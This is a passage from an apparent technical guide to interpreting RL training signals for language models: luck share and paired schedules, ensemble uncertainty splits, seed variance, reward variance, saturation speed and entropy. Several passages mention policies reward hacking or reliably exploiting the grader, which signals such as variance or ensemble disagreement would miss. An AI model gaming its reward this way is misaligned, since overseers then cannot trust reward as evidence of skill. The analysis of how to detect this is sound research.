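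Grading the same output several times would reveal random flips, but it can miss inconsistency when the grader is a language model. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 60 travel plans written for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each that changed the presentation but not the content. One of the three judges, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, but its scores across versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, on a scale where weak plans averaged about 3.

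In a log, this error would look like policy sampling, because the policy chooses the wording. Zheng and colleagues also calculate how often such errors mislead GRPO. Take a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from its group's mean. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, its advantage has the correct sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

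where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution and SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. With eight rollouts, this is 86% when the two variances are equal and 70% when the error variance is four times larger.

### Giving every rollout the same luck

If environmental luck distorts comparisons within a group, one remedy is to give all rollouts in the group the same luck, which Sakib calls pairing. The rollouts share one randomly drawn schedule of events, but the policy still samples each rollout independently. The schedule ties each event to a particular request (say, the second attempt to cancel order 14), so the same request meets the same event in every rollout, even when the rollouts make their calls in a different order.

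Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards from $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ to $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$, a 37% reduction when the luck share $\lambda$ is 0.37. However, pairing makes the group worse for estimating the pass rate. Eight rollouts under a shared schedule are equivalent to only $8/(1+7\lambda)$ independent ones, or about 2.2 in this example, so the confidence bounds from the previous section would be much too narrow.

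Nor does pairing always make the policy update less noisy. An update multiplies each advantage by the rollout's score $S_i$, the gradient of its log probability, and the result depends on how those gradients line up. For one-sided grader flips, Sakib proves that pairing lowers the variance of the mean-centred gradient exactly when

$$G^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|u|^2\big] < \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in C} |S_i - m|^2\Big]$$

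Here $u$ is the group's gradient without grader noise, $C$ is the set of truly successful rollouts, and $m$ is the average score of the whole group. The condition holds when $u$ is small compared with the spread of scores among successful rollouts. It fails in a one-step problem with two actions, where pairing reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient.

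Sakib then tested pairing on Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. A program compared the final records with the correct ones. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of failing or returning bad data. In the other, the grader marked 10% of correct results as wrong. Each condition had three paired and three unpaired runs of 100 steps, with 24 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt.

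A protocol registered on 8 September 2026 set the criteria for success before all the runs except a pilot, which Sakib disclosed. The measure of learning was true success averaged over training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Registered test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luck share before training, tool faults | At least 0.15 | Met: 0.33 to 0.38 |
| All-correct groups with unequal rewards, grader flips | Within 0.07 of 0.57 unpaired, at most 0.02 paired | Met: 0.558 and 0 |
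| Gradient variance | Lower with pairing at every checkpoint (flips) or most checkpoints (faults) | Met: 21–30% lower (flips), 40–63% lower (faults) |
| Learning, tool faults | Mean gain of at least 0.03, positive on every seed | Missed: +0.037, but −0.002 on one seed |
| Learning, grader flips | Same | Missed: +0.003, and negative on one seed |
| Recovery when the first attempt at every write fails | Mean gain of at least 5 points, positive on every seed | Met: +5.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to +12.2 |
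| Fault types absent from training | Lower 90% bound above −3 points | Met: +2.3 points, lower bound −0.4 |

This is good evidence that pairing removes noise from reward comparisons, but weak evidence that removing it helps the policy learn. Under tool faults, final success averaged 66.8% with pairing and 61.8% without, and the gains on individual seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. With gains this uneven, three seeds are too few to tell whether the improvement is real. Pairing may also have a drawback, since 52–54% of the paired groups had identical rewards and so gave the policy no learning signal, compared with about 13% of unpaired groups.

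The luck share was only 0.03 in the first version of the simulator and reached 0.33 after Sakib redesigned the faults, so it reflects the simulator more than tool-using agents in general. It also rose during training, to between 0.44 and 0.53. In one run with more detailed measurements, the variance of reward differences under a shared schedule fell by a third, while the variance under separate schedules barely changed. The luck share can therefore rise as a policy becomes more competent, because a steadier policy leaves more of the remaining variation due to the environment.

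Replaying schedules is probably more useful for evaluation than for training. Sakib tested every policy on the same tasks under the same schedules, so no policy could look better merely because it encountered fewer faults.

### Chance and ignorance

The sources of variance described so far are all forms of chance, but a policy or predictor can also be uncertain because it has not learned enough. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the task aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the outcome of a fair coin flip.

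The usual way to estimate both is to train an ensemble, meaning several models that differ in their starting weights or their training data, and to compare their predictions. Let member $i$ of $N$ give the possible outcomes the probabilities $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these. With $H$ for entropy,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

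The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the identity of the member. It measures how much knowing which member made the prediction tells us about the predicted outcome, so it is zero when all members agree.

Suppose two members predict whether an attempt will succeed, and both say 50/50. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, and so is each member's own entropy, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one member is certain of success and the other is certain of failure, the average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each member's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. At least one of the two must be wrong, and more data should show which.

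*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the labels by arguing that fixing a single hypothesis essentially removes epistemic uncertainty, so any entropy left in that hypothesis's prediction comes from the task.

There is a version for variances too, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers to entropy. If $p_i$ is now member $i$'s predicted probability of success,

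$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \text{Var}(p_i)$$

This is the law of total variance again, with ensemble members in place of schedules. A single GRPO run can't measure epistemic uncertainty this way because all the rollouts in a group come from one policy, which is one member. More rollouts improve the estimate of that member's probabilities but give no information about what another member would have learned.

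The mutual information term became prominent in machine learning through *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), which used it to choose the most informative examples to label. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied the full split to neural networks and used it in reinforcement learning to distinguish risk caused by a faulty model of the environment from risk caused by noise. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the 2017 paper with formalising the split and Smith and Gal (2018) with popularising it.

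### Ensembles that flag unfamiliar states

In reinforcement learning, ensembles in this area have mainly been used to detect situations that the policy did not meet in training. Members trained on the same experience should agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. *DADAgger* (2023) trains an ensemble of policies and gets the right action from an expert only in the states where they disagree most. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applies the idea to driving, using an ensemble to estimate the value of each action (the expected total future reward). A predefined backup policy takes over when the members' estimates differ by more than a threshold.

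Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that value ensembles gave more reliable epistemic estimates than dropout, which uses less compute and randomly switches off parts of one network. Later results were mixed. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of simple control tasks and scored detectors by AUC, the probability that an unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a familiar one (0.5 is chance). When they lengthened the pole in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the ensemble's AUC was 0.993. On Pendulum, its best AUC was 0.619, below dropout's 0.727. Each figure is the best over many altered versions of the task, so typical performance was lower.

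In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) tested the more basic requirement that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent gains experience. In their value ensembles, it rose or failed to settle. The ensembles were also poor at detecting unfamiliar states, even though those states were random noise. A network that models how densely the training data cover each state did well on both tests. Ordinary training doesn't force ensemble members to disagree on new inputs, which probably explains why results vary so much between tasks.

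*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared this kind of alarm with seven other detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. The ensemble members predicted the next state instead of the value, and their disagreement had a mean AUC of 0.720, which ranked fourth. At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, it also flagged 64% of normal ones.

At best, disagreement is a rough sign that a policy is facing situations unlike those it trained on. It is relevant to whether competence will carry over to new tasks, but it is little help in detecting reward hacking, because policies that have all learned the same exploit will agree with one another. Ensembles of reward models, discussed later, have a similar weakness.

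### Can the two parts be separated?

Critics have challenged both the definitions and the estimates. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) identified several incoherencies in the entropy measures and questioned whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to the total. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach* repeats, is that mutual information, the measure of the epistemic part, is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.19 when members' probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing, but 0.69 when half the members are certain of success and half are certain of failure.

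*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms conflate several ideas, including a model's internal state of information, its predictive performance and the spread of the data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives many of the competing definitions from a common framework. The framework helps explain why the definitions differ, but a developer still has to choose one.

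Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to be correlated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared them with reference values based on human labels of ImageNet photographs. The true aleatoric part and the models' epistemic part were somewhat correlated, but considerably less than the two estimates were. The correlation between the estimates is therefore partly real and partly produced by the estimation methods.

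*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is arithmetic. With finitely many ensemble members, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible. For example, if one of two members gives success a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.9, their total uncertainty is 0.199, of which 0.163 is aleatoric and 0.036 epistemic. That is the largest epistemic part possible for two members with that total. The uncertainty of a confident pair will therefore always appear mostly aleatoric, whatever the reason the two members disagree.

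This constraint applies up to an aleatoric uncertainty of $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.35 for two members and 0.07 for ten. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary only for two outcomes, but their simulations agree with it for more. In their image-classification experiments, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. This is a problem for applying the method to large, confident language models. Adding members raised the epistemic share, but training ten copies of such a model is rarely affordable.

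The luck share is more reliable because the developer measures it experimentally, by holding the schedule fixed and rerunning the policy. An ensemble split has no such control and depends on whether disagreement among the members happens to reflect their epistemic uncertainty. It may still rank inputs usefully, but its two numbers should not be treated as separate measurements of noise and epistemic uncertainty.

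### Variation between training runs

A training run is also only one sample of the results a method can produce, because the random seed affects which data the policy sees, in what order, and which rollouts it samples. In *WinDOM* (2026), a GRPO study of models that locate items on a computer screen, the seed controlled all three, including the choice of 8,000 training prompts, while the starting weights were identical. Accuracy differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points across three seeds.

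Reinforcement learning results can depend heavily on the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two sets of five. The average learning curves of the two sets were significantly different.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale, with 100 runs on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the distributions were consistent with a normal curve. On one task, 30% of PPO runs failed and the rest succeeded, so hardly any run performed near the mean. They also criticise the common practice of reporting a standard error, because it measures uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as runs are added, even if individual runs remain just as unpredictable.

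Language models usually show less variation, probably because every run starts from the same capable model. For GRPO on mathematics, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.45 points. For models trained to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7–1.0 at 7 billion. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a margin of ±0.02, or two percentage points, on a run's eventual performance.

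One exception is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found a range of 7.7 points between seeds, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe it tested. Behaviour can also vary between seeds when accuracy is stable. In *QLPO* (2026), the accuracy of a 7B model trained with GRPO had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, but its average response length varied by about 12%.

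Almost all of these language-model figures come from three seeds, which is too few to measure variation well. If results are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.45 from three runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. Three runs can also miss infrequent failures. If 30% of runs fail, all three will succeed 34% of the time, and it takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

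Fixing the seed does not solve the problem either. Sakib repeated one of the grader-flip runs with the same seed, data and schedules on a different type of accelerator. Average true success during training was 0.902 on one accelerator and 0.852 on the other. That gap is larger than the mean effect of pairing in either condition, although a single repetition can't show that the hardware caused it.

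Whether a single seed is enough depends on the claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one seed for a quantity averaged over many prompts if the developer can bound its variance from within the run. It rejects one seed as support for a two-point gain in accuracy or for the claim that a method is stable. By the same logic, a developer who wants to know whether a particular checkpoint is competent can test that checkpoint thoroughly without a second run. The developer needs a second run to credit the training method or to expect the next run to behave the same way, since even the step at which reward hacking begins can differ between seeds.

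## Reading reward variance and the speed of saturation

Measuring the luck share takes special reruns, but every GRPO run already yields the reward variance within each group. When the grader is reliable and the environment adds no luck, this variance depends only on the pass rate.

### Variance and unanimous groups

A yes-or-no reward $r$ is either 0 or 1, so $r^2 = r$. Its variance is therefore

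$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The average variance within groups of $G$ rollouts is slightly lower, at $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, because rewards lie closer to their own group's mean than to $p$. With groups of eight and $p = 0.5$, the logged variance should be about 0.22 instead of 0.25.

A group is unanimous when all its rewards are equal. All $G$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

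$$\Pr[\text{unanimous}] = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Average variance, G = 8 | Chance of unanimity, G = 8 | Chance of unanimity, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

For a single prompt, the variance adds nothing to the pass rate. It becomes informative when the developer averages it over many prompts with different pass rates $p_i$, because

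$$\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p_i)$$

Suppose mean reward is 0.8. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time on every prompt, the average within-group variance is 0.16 (ignoring the small correction for group size). If it always solves 80% of the prompts and never solves the rest, the average variance is 0. At a given mean reward, low variance therefore means the policy reliably solves the same prompts, which is the first test of competence.

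Uneven pass rates also produce many more unanimous groups than you would expect from the mean reward. If the policy never solves half the prompts and solves the other half 80% of the time, the mean reward is 0.4. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.4, only 2% of groups of eight would be unanimous, but in this mixture 58% are. Real runs look more like the mixture. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero variance in 59% of 16,882 recorded steps of a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. In the maths runs in *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), 54% of groups were unanimous for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

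Unanimous groups provide no learning signal because all their advantages are 0, and removing the division by the standard deviation would not change that. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this with 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained the model on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

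In mixed groups, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages to the same overall spread, whether one rollout succeeded or four did. Under standard GRPO, the share of unanimous groups is therefore a better guide than the average variance to how much learning signal remains.

### What zero variance is compatible with

Every response in a group gets the same reward when the policy has mastered the prompt, but also when it has no chance of solving it, recalls the answer, or can reliably exploit the grader. Mean reward distinguishes prompts the policy can't solve from the other cases, so it's worth logging all-right and all-wrong groups separately. In the *EP-GRPO* run, the share of these zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Because that figure combines all-right and all-wrong groups, the rise could reflect more mastered prompts, more unsolvable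 ones, or both.

Separate logging doesn't help with the remaining three cases. The solver, the reciter and the lister from the train puzzle all had a mean reward of 1 and a variance of 0.

A policy may lose even real mastery of a prompt, because the reward on that prompt no longer changes the policy but updates from other prompts still do. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested prompts on which every rollout had once been correct. In 269 of 1,275 retests (21%), the new group contained both correct and incorrect rollouts.

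This figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 yields a mixed group of eight rollouts 22% of the time, so the policy might not have changed. Qin and colleagues ran a more convincing second experiment. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay, and counted a prompt as retained only if all 16 rollouts were correct. The gap in retention grew as the delay increased from 5 to 40 steps, which constant pass rates would not produce. Part of the gap comes from the extra training in an early review, but a policy that wasn't drifting would have gained little from it. Using about 2% of training prompts for reviews also raised average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%.

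The current variance also doesn't predict what a prompt will contribute later. The policy's solve rate on a prompt may rise from 5% to 20%, so that the prompt starts producing mixed groups. A prompt whose solve rate rises from 55% to 92% will soon stop producing them. Ellison and colleagues estimated these changes by training briefly on 512 prompts, then sampled the first kind more often in the main run. For the 1.7B model, the share of mixed groups rose from 46% to 61%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%.

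### Falling variance as a warning of collapse

The RAGEN experiments are the best-known case of reward variance falling before reward does. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on four tasks:

- Bandit, a choice between two options with random payoffs
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
- Frozen Lake, a walk across slippery ice
- WebShop, shopping on a simulated website

Training used a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop and a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. Each batch contained 8 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and training lasted 100 to 200 steps. Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved early and then collapsed, as the models settled into repetitive phrasing.

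| Run (trained with PPO) | Reward standard deviation | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 |
| Bandit | reaches its low around step 70 | peaks at step 120 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 |

The fall in reward standard deviation gave a warning 50 steps early on Frozen Lake and no warning on Sokoban. On Bandit, mean reward kept rising for about 50 steps after the standard deviation reached its lowest point, so stopping the run there would have lost those gains. Wang and colleagues describe the fall as an early indicator of convergence, which may be good or bad. Three runs are also too few to estimate the signal's false alarm rate.

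Some evidence suggests that low variance contributes to the collapse. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 75% of prompts with the highest reward standard deviation, training on Frozen Lake stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100. When they kept only the top 50%, it didn't collapse.

However, a collapse warning forecasts reward and has little bearing on whether the policy is skilled. A policy that reliably exploits the grader will never trigger the warning if its reward never falls. Even without a collapse, some rollouts from the RAGEN agents earned high reward with incoherent or hallucinated reasoning, and on Bandit the average reasoning length shrank from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps. Bandit may require no more reasoning than that, but the reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

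Other statistics can give more warning than variance. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's turns per episode spiked about 15 steps before its reward fell. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of agents that earned extra reward for predictions, found that single signals such as falling entropy also appeared in healthy runs. A combination of three signals detected all three held-out collapses of the kind it was designed for, 13 to 73 steps in advance.

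### How quickly reward saturates

Variance in a group disappears as its pass rate approaches 1, so a run that reaches maximum reward quickly also loses its learning signal quickly. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, argue that this speed helps distinguish learning from memorisation. If $\bar r_t$ is mean training reward at step $t$ and $\bar r_{\max}$ is the highest value in a run of $T$ steps, they define the saturation step as

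$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t \le T-50 : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}$$

The saturation step depends on the run's own maximum reward, so a developer can calculate it only after the run, and even a run that levels off at a reward of 0.6 has one. The estimate is also noisy. Each step in the study used 512 rollouts, so at a success rate of 95% the standard error of mean reward is about one percentage point, as large as the margin in the definition.

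The main experiment trained each model on eight problems for 496 steps. In 16 attempts before training, the model had solved each problem at least once but not every time. The table gives gains in percentage points from the start of training to the saturation step, on two benchmarks from the training subject and one from another subject.

| Training subject | Model | Saturation step | Gains, same subject | Gain, other subject |
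|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 and 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 and 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Maths | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 and 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 and 16.9 | 25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 and 13.3 | 32.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 and 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 and 19.8 | 21.0 |
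| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 and 1.8 | 9.1 |

The Llama models saturated fastest in every subject and usually gained least. The relationship is looser than the paper's summary suggests, though. On one of the two graph puzzles, the Llama model gained more than the Qwen model despite saturating five times as fast. Between the two small Qwen models, the slower one did better on most benchmarks but not on MATH-500. (An appendix table widens that exception by putting the faster model's MATH-500 gain at 42.6 points instead of 32.1.)

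Gains after saturation were usually small. More data made little difference to the Qwen models in maths and science, but the Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

### Training on wrong answers

Rahman and colleagues then took 2,048 problems and replaced the correct answers to some of them with the wrong answer the model gave most often in 96 attempts. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, test performance in most settings stayed close to performance after training on uncorrupted labels. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated when 50% or more were corrupted.

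For Llama on maths, the training reward curves were nearly identical at every level of corruption, even though test performance fell. A developer watching only the reward could not have told whether the model was learning correct answers or wrong ones.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but the false labels were Llama's own most common mistakes, so the model could instead have earned reward by making those mistakes more consistently, without memorising anything new about individual problems. Under either explanation, lack of skill did not slow the rise in its reward.

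In a third setting, the reward came from majority votes among the models' own outputs or from the models' confidence in them, and most models eventually failed. The majority-vote runs are mainly relevant to agreement, which a later section covers.

### Diversity and faithful reasoning

One might expect the fast-saturating models to explore too little. To test this, Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of responses used different strategies. They grouped similar responses into $K$ clusters. If a share $q_i$ of the responses falls in cluster $i$, the diversity score is

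$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\big) - 1}{K - 1}$$

or 0 when there is only one cluster. On the maths training problems, Llama scored higher than Qwen after saturation, although it generalised worse.

Because the score is divided by $K-1$, it measures how evenly the responses are spread over the clusters, not how many clusters there are. Sixteen responses split evenly between two strategies score 1, but sixteen responses spread over nine strategies, with eight in one and one in each of the others, score only 0.58. Llama's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it tried more strategies.

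Rahman and colleagues also measured faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. They used OpenAI's o3 to label each response as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. A wrong answer can count as aligned if the reasoning leads to it, so this measure differs from CoT-Pass@K, which checks whether the reasoning is correct. In maths, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers had aligned reasoning.

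In all three subjects, the model that generalised best had the highest faithful diversity, which is the diversity score calculated only over aligned responses. Faithfulness alone did not distinguish the models in every subject. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers had aligned reasoning, and on graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen had similar shares of correct answers with aligned reasoning.

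This plausibly explains why raw diversity misleads, since a policy can reach an answer by many routes that don't justify it. But the evidence consists of the rankings of two or three models in each of three subjects, with 8 prompts per measurement. Other language models agreed substantially with o3's judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that check covered only 16 outputs, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It would not reveal whether o3 is harsher on Llama's style of writing.

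### Does fast saturation mean memorisation?

The most obvious problem with the comparison is that it confounds saturation speed with model family. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text before reinforcement learning. Some of its advantage on MATH-500 may be recall, given evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete truncated questions from that benchmark. The Llama models were also already instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models were base models, which had more to gain just from formatting their answers correctly.

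Rahman and colleagues addressed the family confound by varying how Llama was trained before reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of the Llama-3.2-3B base model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then made two models from each version, with and without the extra training, by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. For the same 43,500 problems, one model learned from full reasoning traces and the other from only the final solutions. Finally, they trained all four models with reinforcement learning on maths with eight problems, with 70% corrupted labels, and with majority-vote rewards.

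Fine-tuning on reasoning traces lengthened the period before saturation and made the reasoning more faithful. Combining it with the extra mathematical text gave the best results in every setting. Fine-tuning on the traces alone gave modest gains, which disappeared under corrupted labels. The extra text alone helped modestly, and only under corrupted labels.

This is good evidence that rapid saturation isn't a fixed trait of the Llama family. It is weaker evidence that slower saturation improves generalisation, because the preparation also changed the model's knowledge and reasoning style. Slower saturation could be a side effect of better preparation rather than a cause of the improvement. A cleaner test would be to slow the rise in reward without changing the starting model and see whether generalisation improves.

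Useful learning can continue after training accuracy saturates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

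The model clearly overfitted the sail problem. The answer key listed 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate and the untrained model gave it far more often, so the model had to learn the less accurate answer to get high reward. After about 1,400 steps, its reasoning on this problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its reasoning on test problems remained readable and accurate. A model can therefore memorise a training example and still improve on other problems.

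The policy could keep learning partly because some groups still contain both successes and failures when accuracy is nearly perfect. Each step sampled 128 groups of eight rollouts, all for the same problem. At a pass rate of 0.99, about 10 of those groups would contain a failure and provide a learning signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used a bonus for higher entropy, which improved the results.

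It's less clear how much mathematical skill the model gained. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, but training with the entropy bonus alone, and no reward for correct answers, raised it by 27.4 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to better formatting, both here and in training on the full dataset. The experiment is stronger evidence that test scores can rise after saturation than that the model learned new mathematics.

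Comparing step counts alone overstates the conflict between the two studies. Rahman and colleagues made one weight update per step and stopped after 496 steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues made eight updates per step, so 496 updates would have taken them only to step 62. Rahman and colleagues may have found little improvement after saturation because their runs were too short to show it. A saturation step also can't serve as a universal threshold unless the developer states the number of updates, the batch size and the amount of data.

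Fast saturation seems to be a reasonable cause for suspicion, particularly when the training set is small, but poor evidence of memorisation by itself. Evaluating the policy on held-out problems at the saturation step and again much later would be more informative. If reward has levelled off and held-out accuracy is flat too, Rahman and colleagues advise spending compute on better preparation instead of more reinforcement learning.

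### Over-trained starting checkpoints

Developers can also fine-tune a model too much before reinforcement learning. They often train it on written solutions, save several checkpoints, and start reinforcement learning from the one with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this practice on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They fine-tuned the model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over 5,000 problems, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with three seeds.

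| Passes of fine-tuning | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the best starting score had the lowest peak and reached it earliest, at step 50, compared with step 250 for the checkpoint with the least fine-tuning. Its early plateau meant that the run had stopped learning rather than learned efficiently.

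Aphale and Liu explain this with the unanimity formula. More than half of groups of eight are unanimous once the pass rate falls below 0.083, the solution of $p^8 + (1-p)^8 = \tfrac12$. In one seed, pass@1 for the most fine-tuned checkpoint fell from 0.187 before GRPO to 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200. By the formula, 85% of groups are unanimous at a pass rate of 0.020. Using larger groups helps only to a limited extent, because doubling the group size only about halves the threshold.

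The DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B checkpoints, by contrast, started with pass@1 between 0.35 and 0.41, well above the threshold, and all improved slightly under GRPO.

The formula explains why a policy with a very low pass rate struggles to recover, but not why this policy's pass rate fell. Most of the fall happened above the threshold, where many groups should still have been mixed. Aphale and Liu tried to rescue the policy with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over all possible tokens during fine-tuning. This raised pass@1 before GRPO to 0.600, a rate at which unanimous groups should have been much less of a problem, yet pass@10 peaked at only 0.214. Adding a KL penalty didn't help either, though each attempt used only one seed and one setting.

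The size of the effect is also uncertain. The peaks in the table come from 20 samples on each of 40 problems. In a fuller evaluation with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the least fine-tuned checkpoint and 0.553 for the most fine-tuned, a gap of 4 points instead of 33. The checkpoint with 1.9 passes did best, at 0.643, and all five scored lower than before GRPO.

Starting pass@1 varied too little to identify the bad checkpoints, so Aphale and Liu propose screening checkpoints by entropy before reinforcement learning. Average entropy fell from 0.227 after one pass of fine-tuning to 0.120 after 5.8 passes. In the seed they used for calibration, a cutoff of 0.18 flagged three of the five checkpoints, including the worst, but missed the one fine-tuned for 3.8 passes, which had the second-lowest peak.

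## Reading policy entropy

Aphale and Liu used entropy to screen checkpoints before reinforcement learning began. Trainers also log entropy at every step of a run, and it usually falls as reward rises. The fall could mean the policy is settling on good answers or that it has stopped exploring, and it is often impossible to tell which from average entropy alone.

### Confident answers, right and wrong

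Token entropy depends only on how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, not on which tokens are most likely. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) average token entropy over the positions in each response and then over the prompts in a batch. Most logs show roughly this average.

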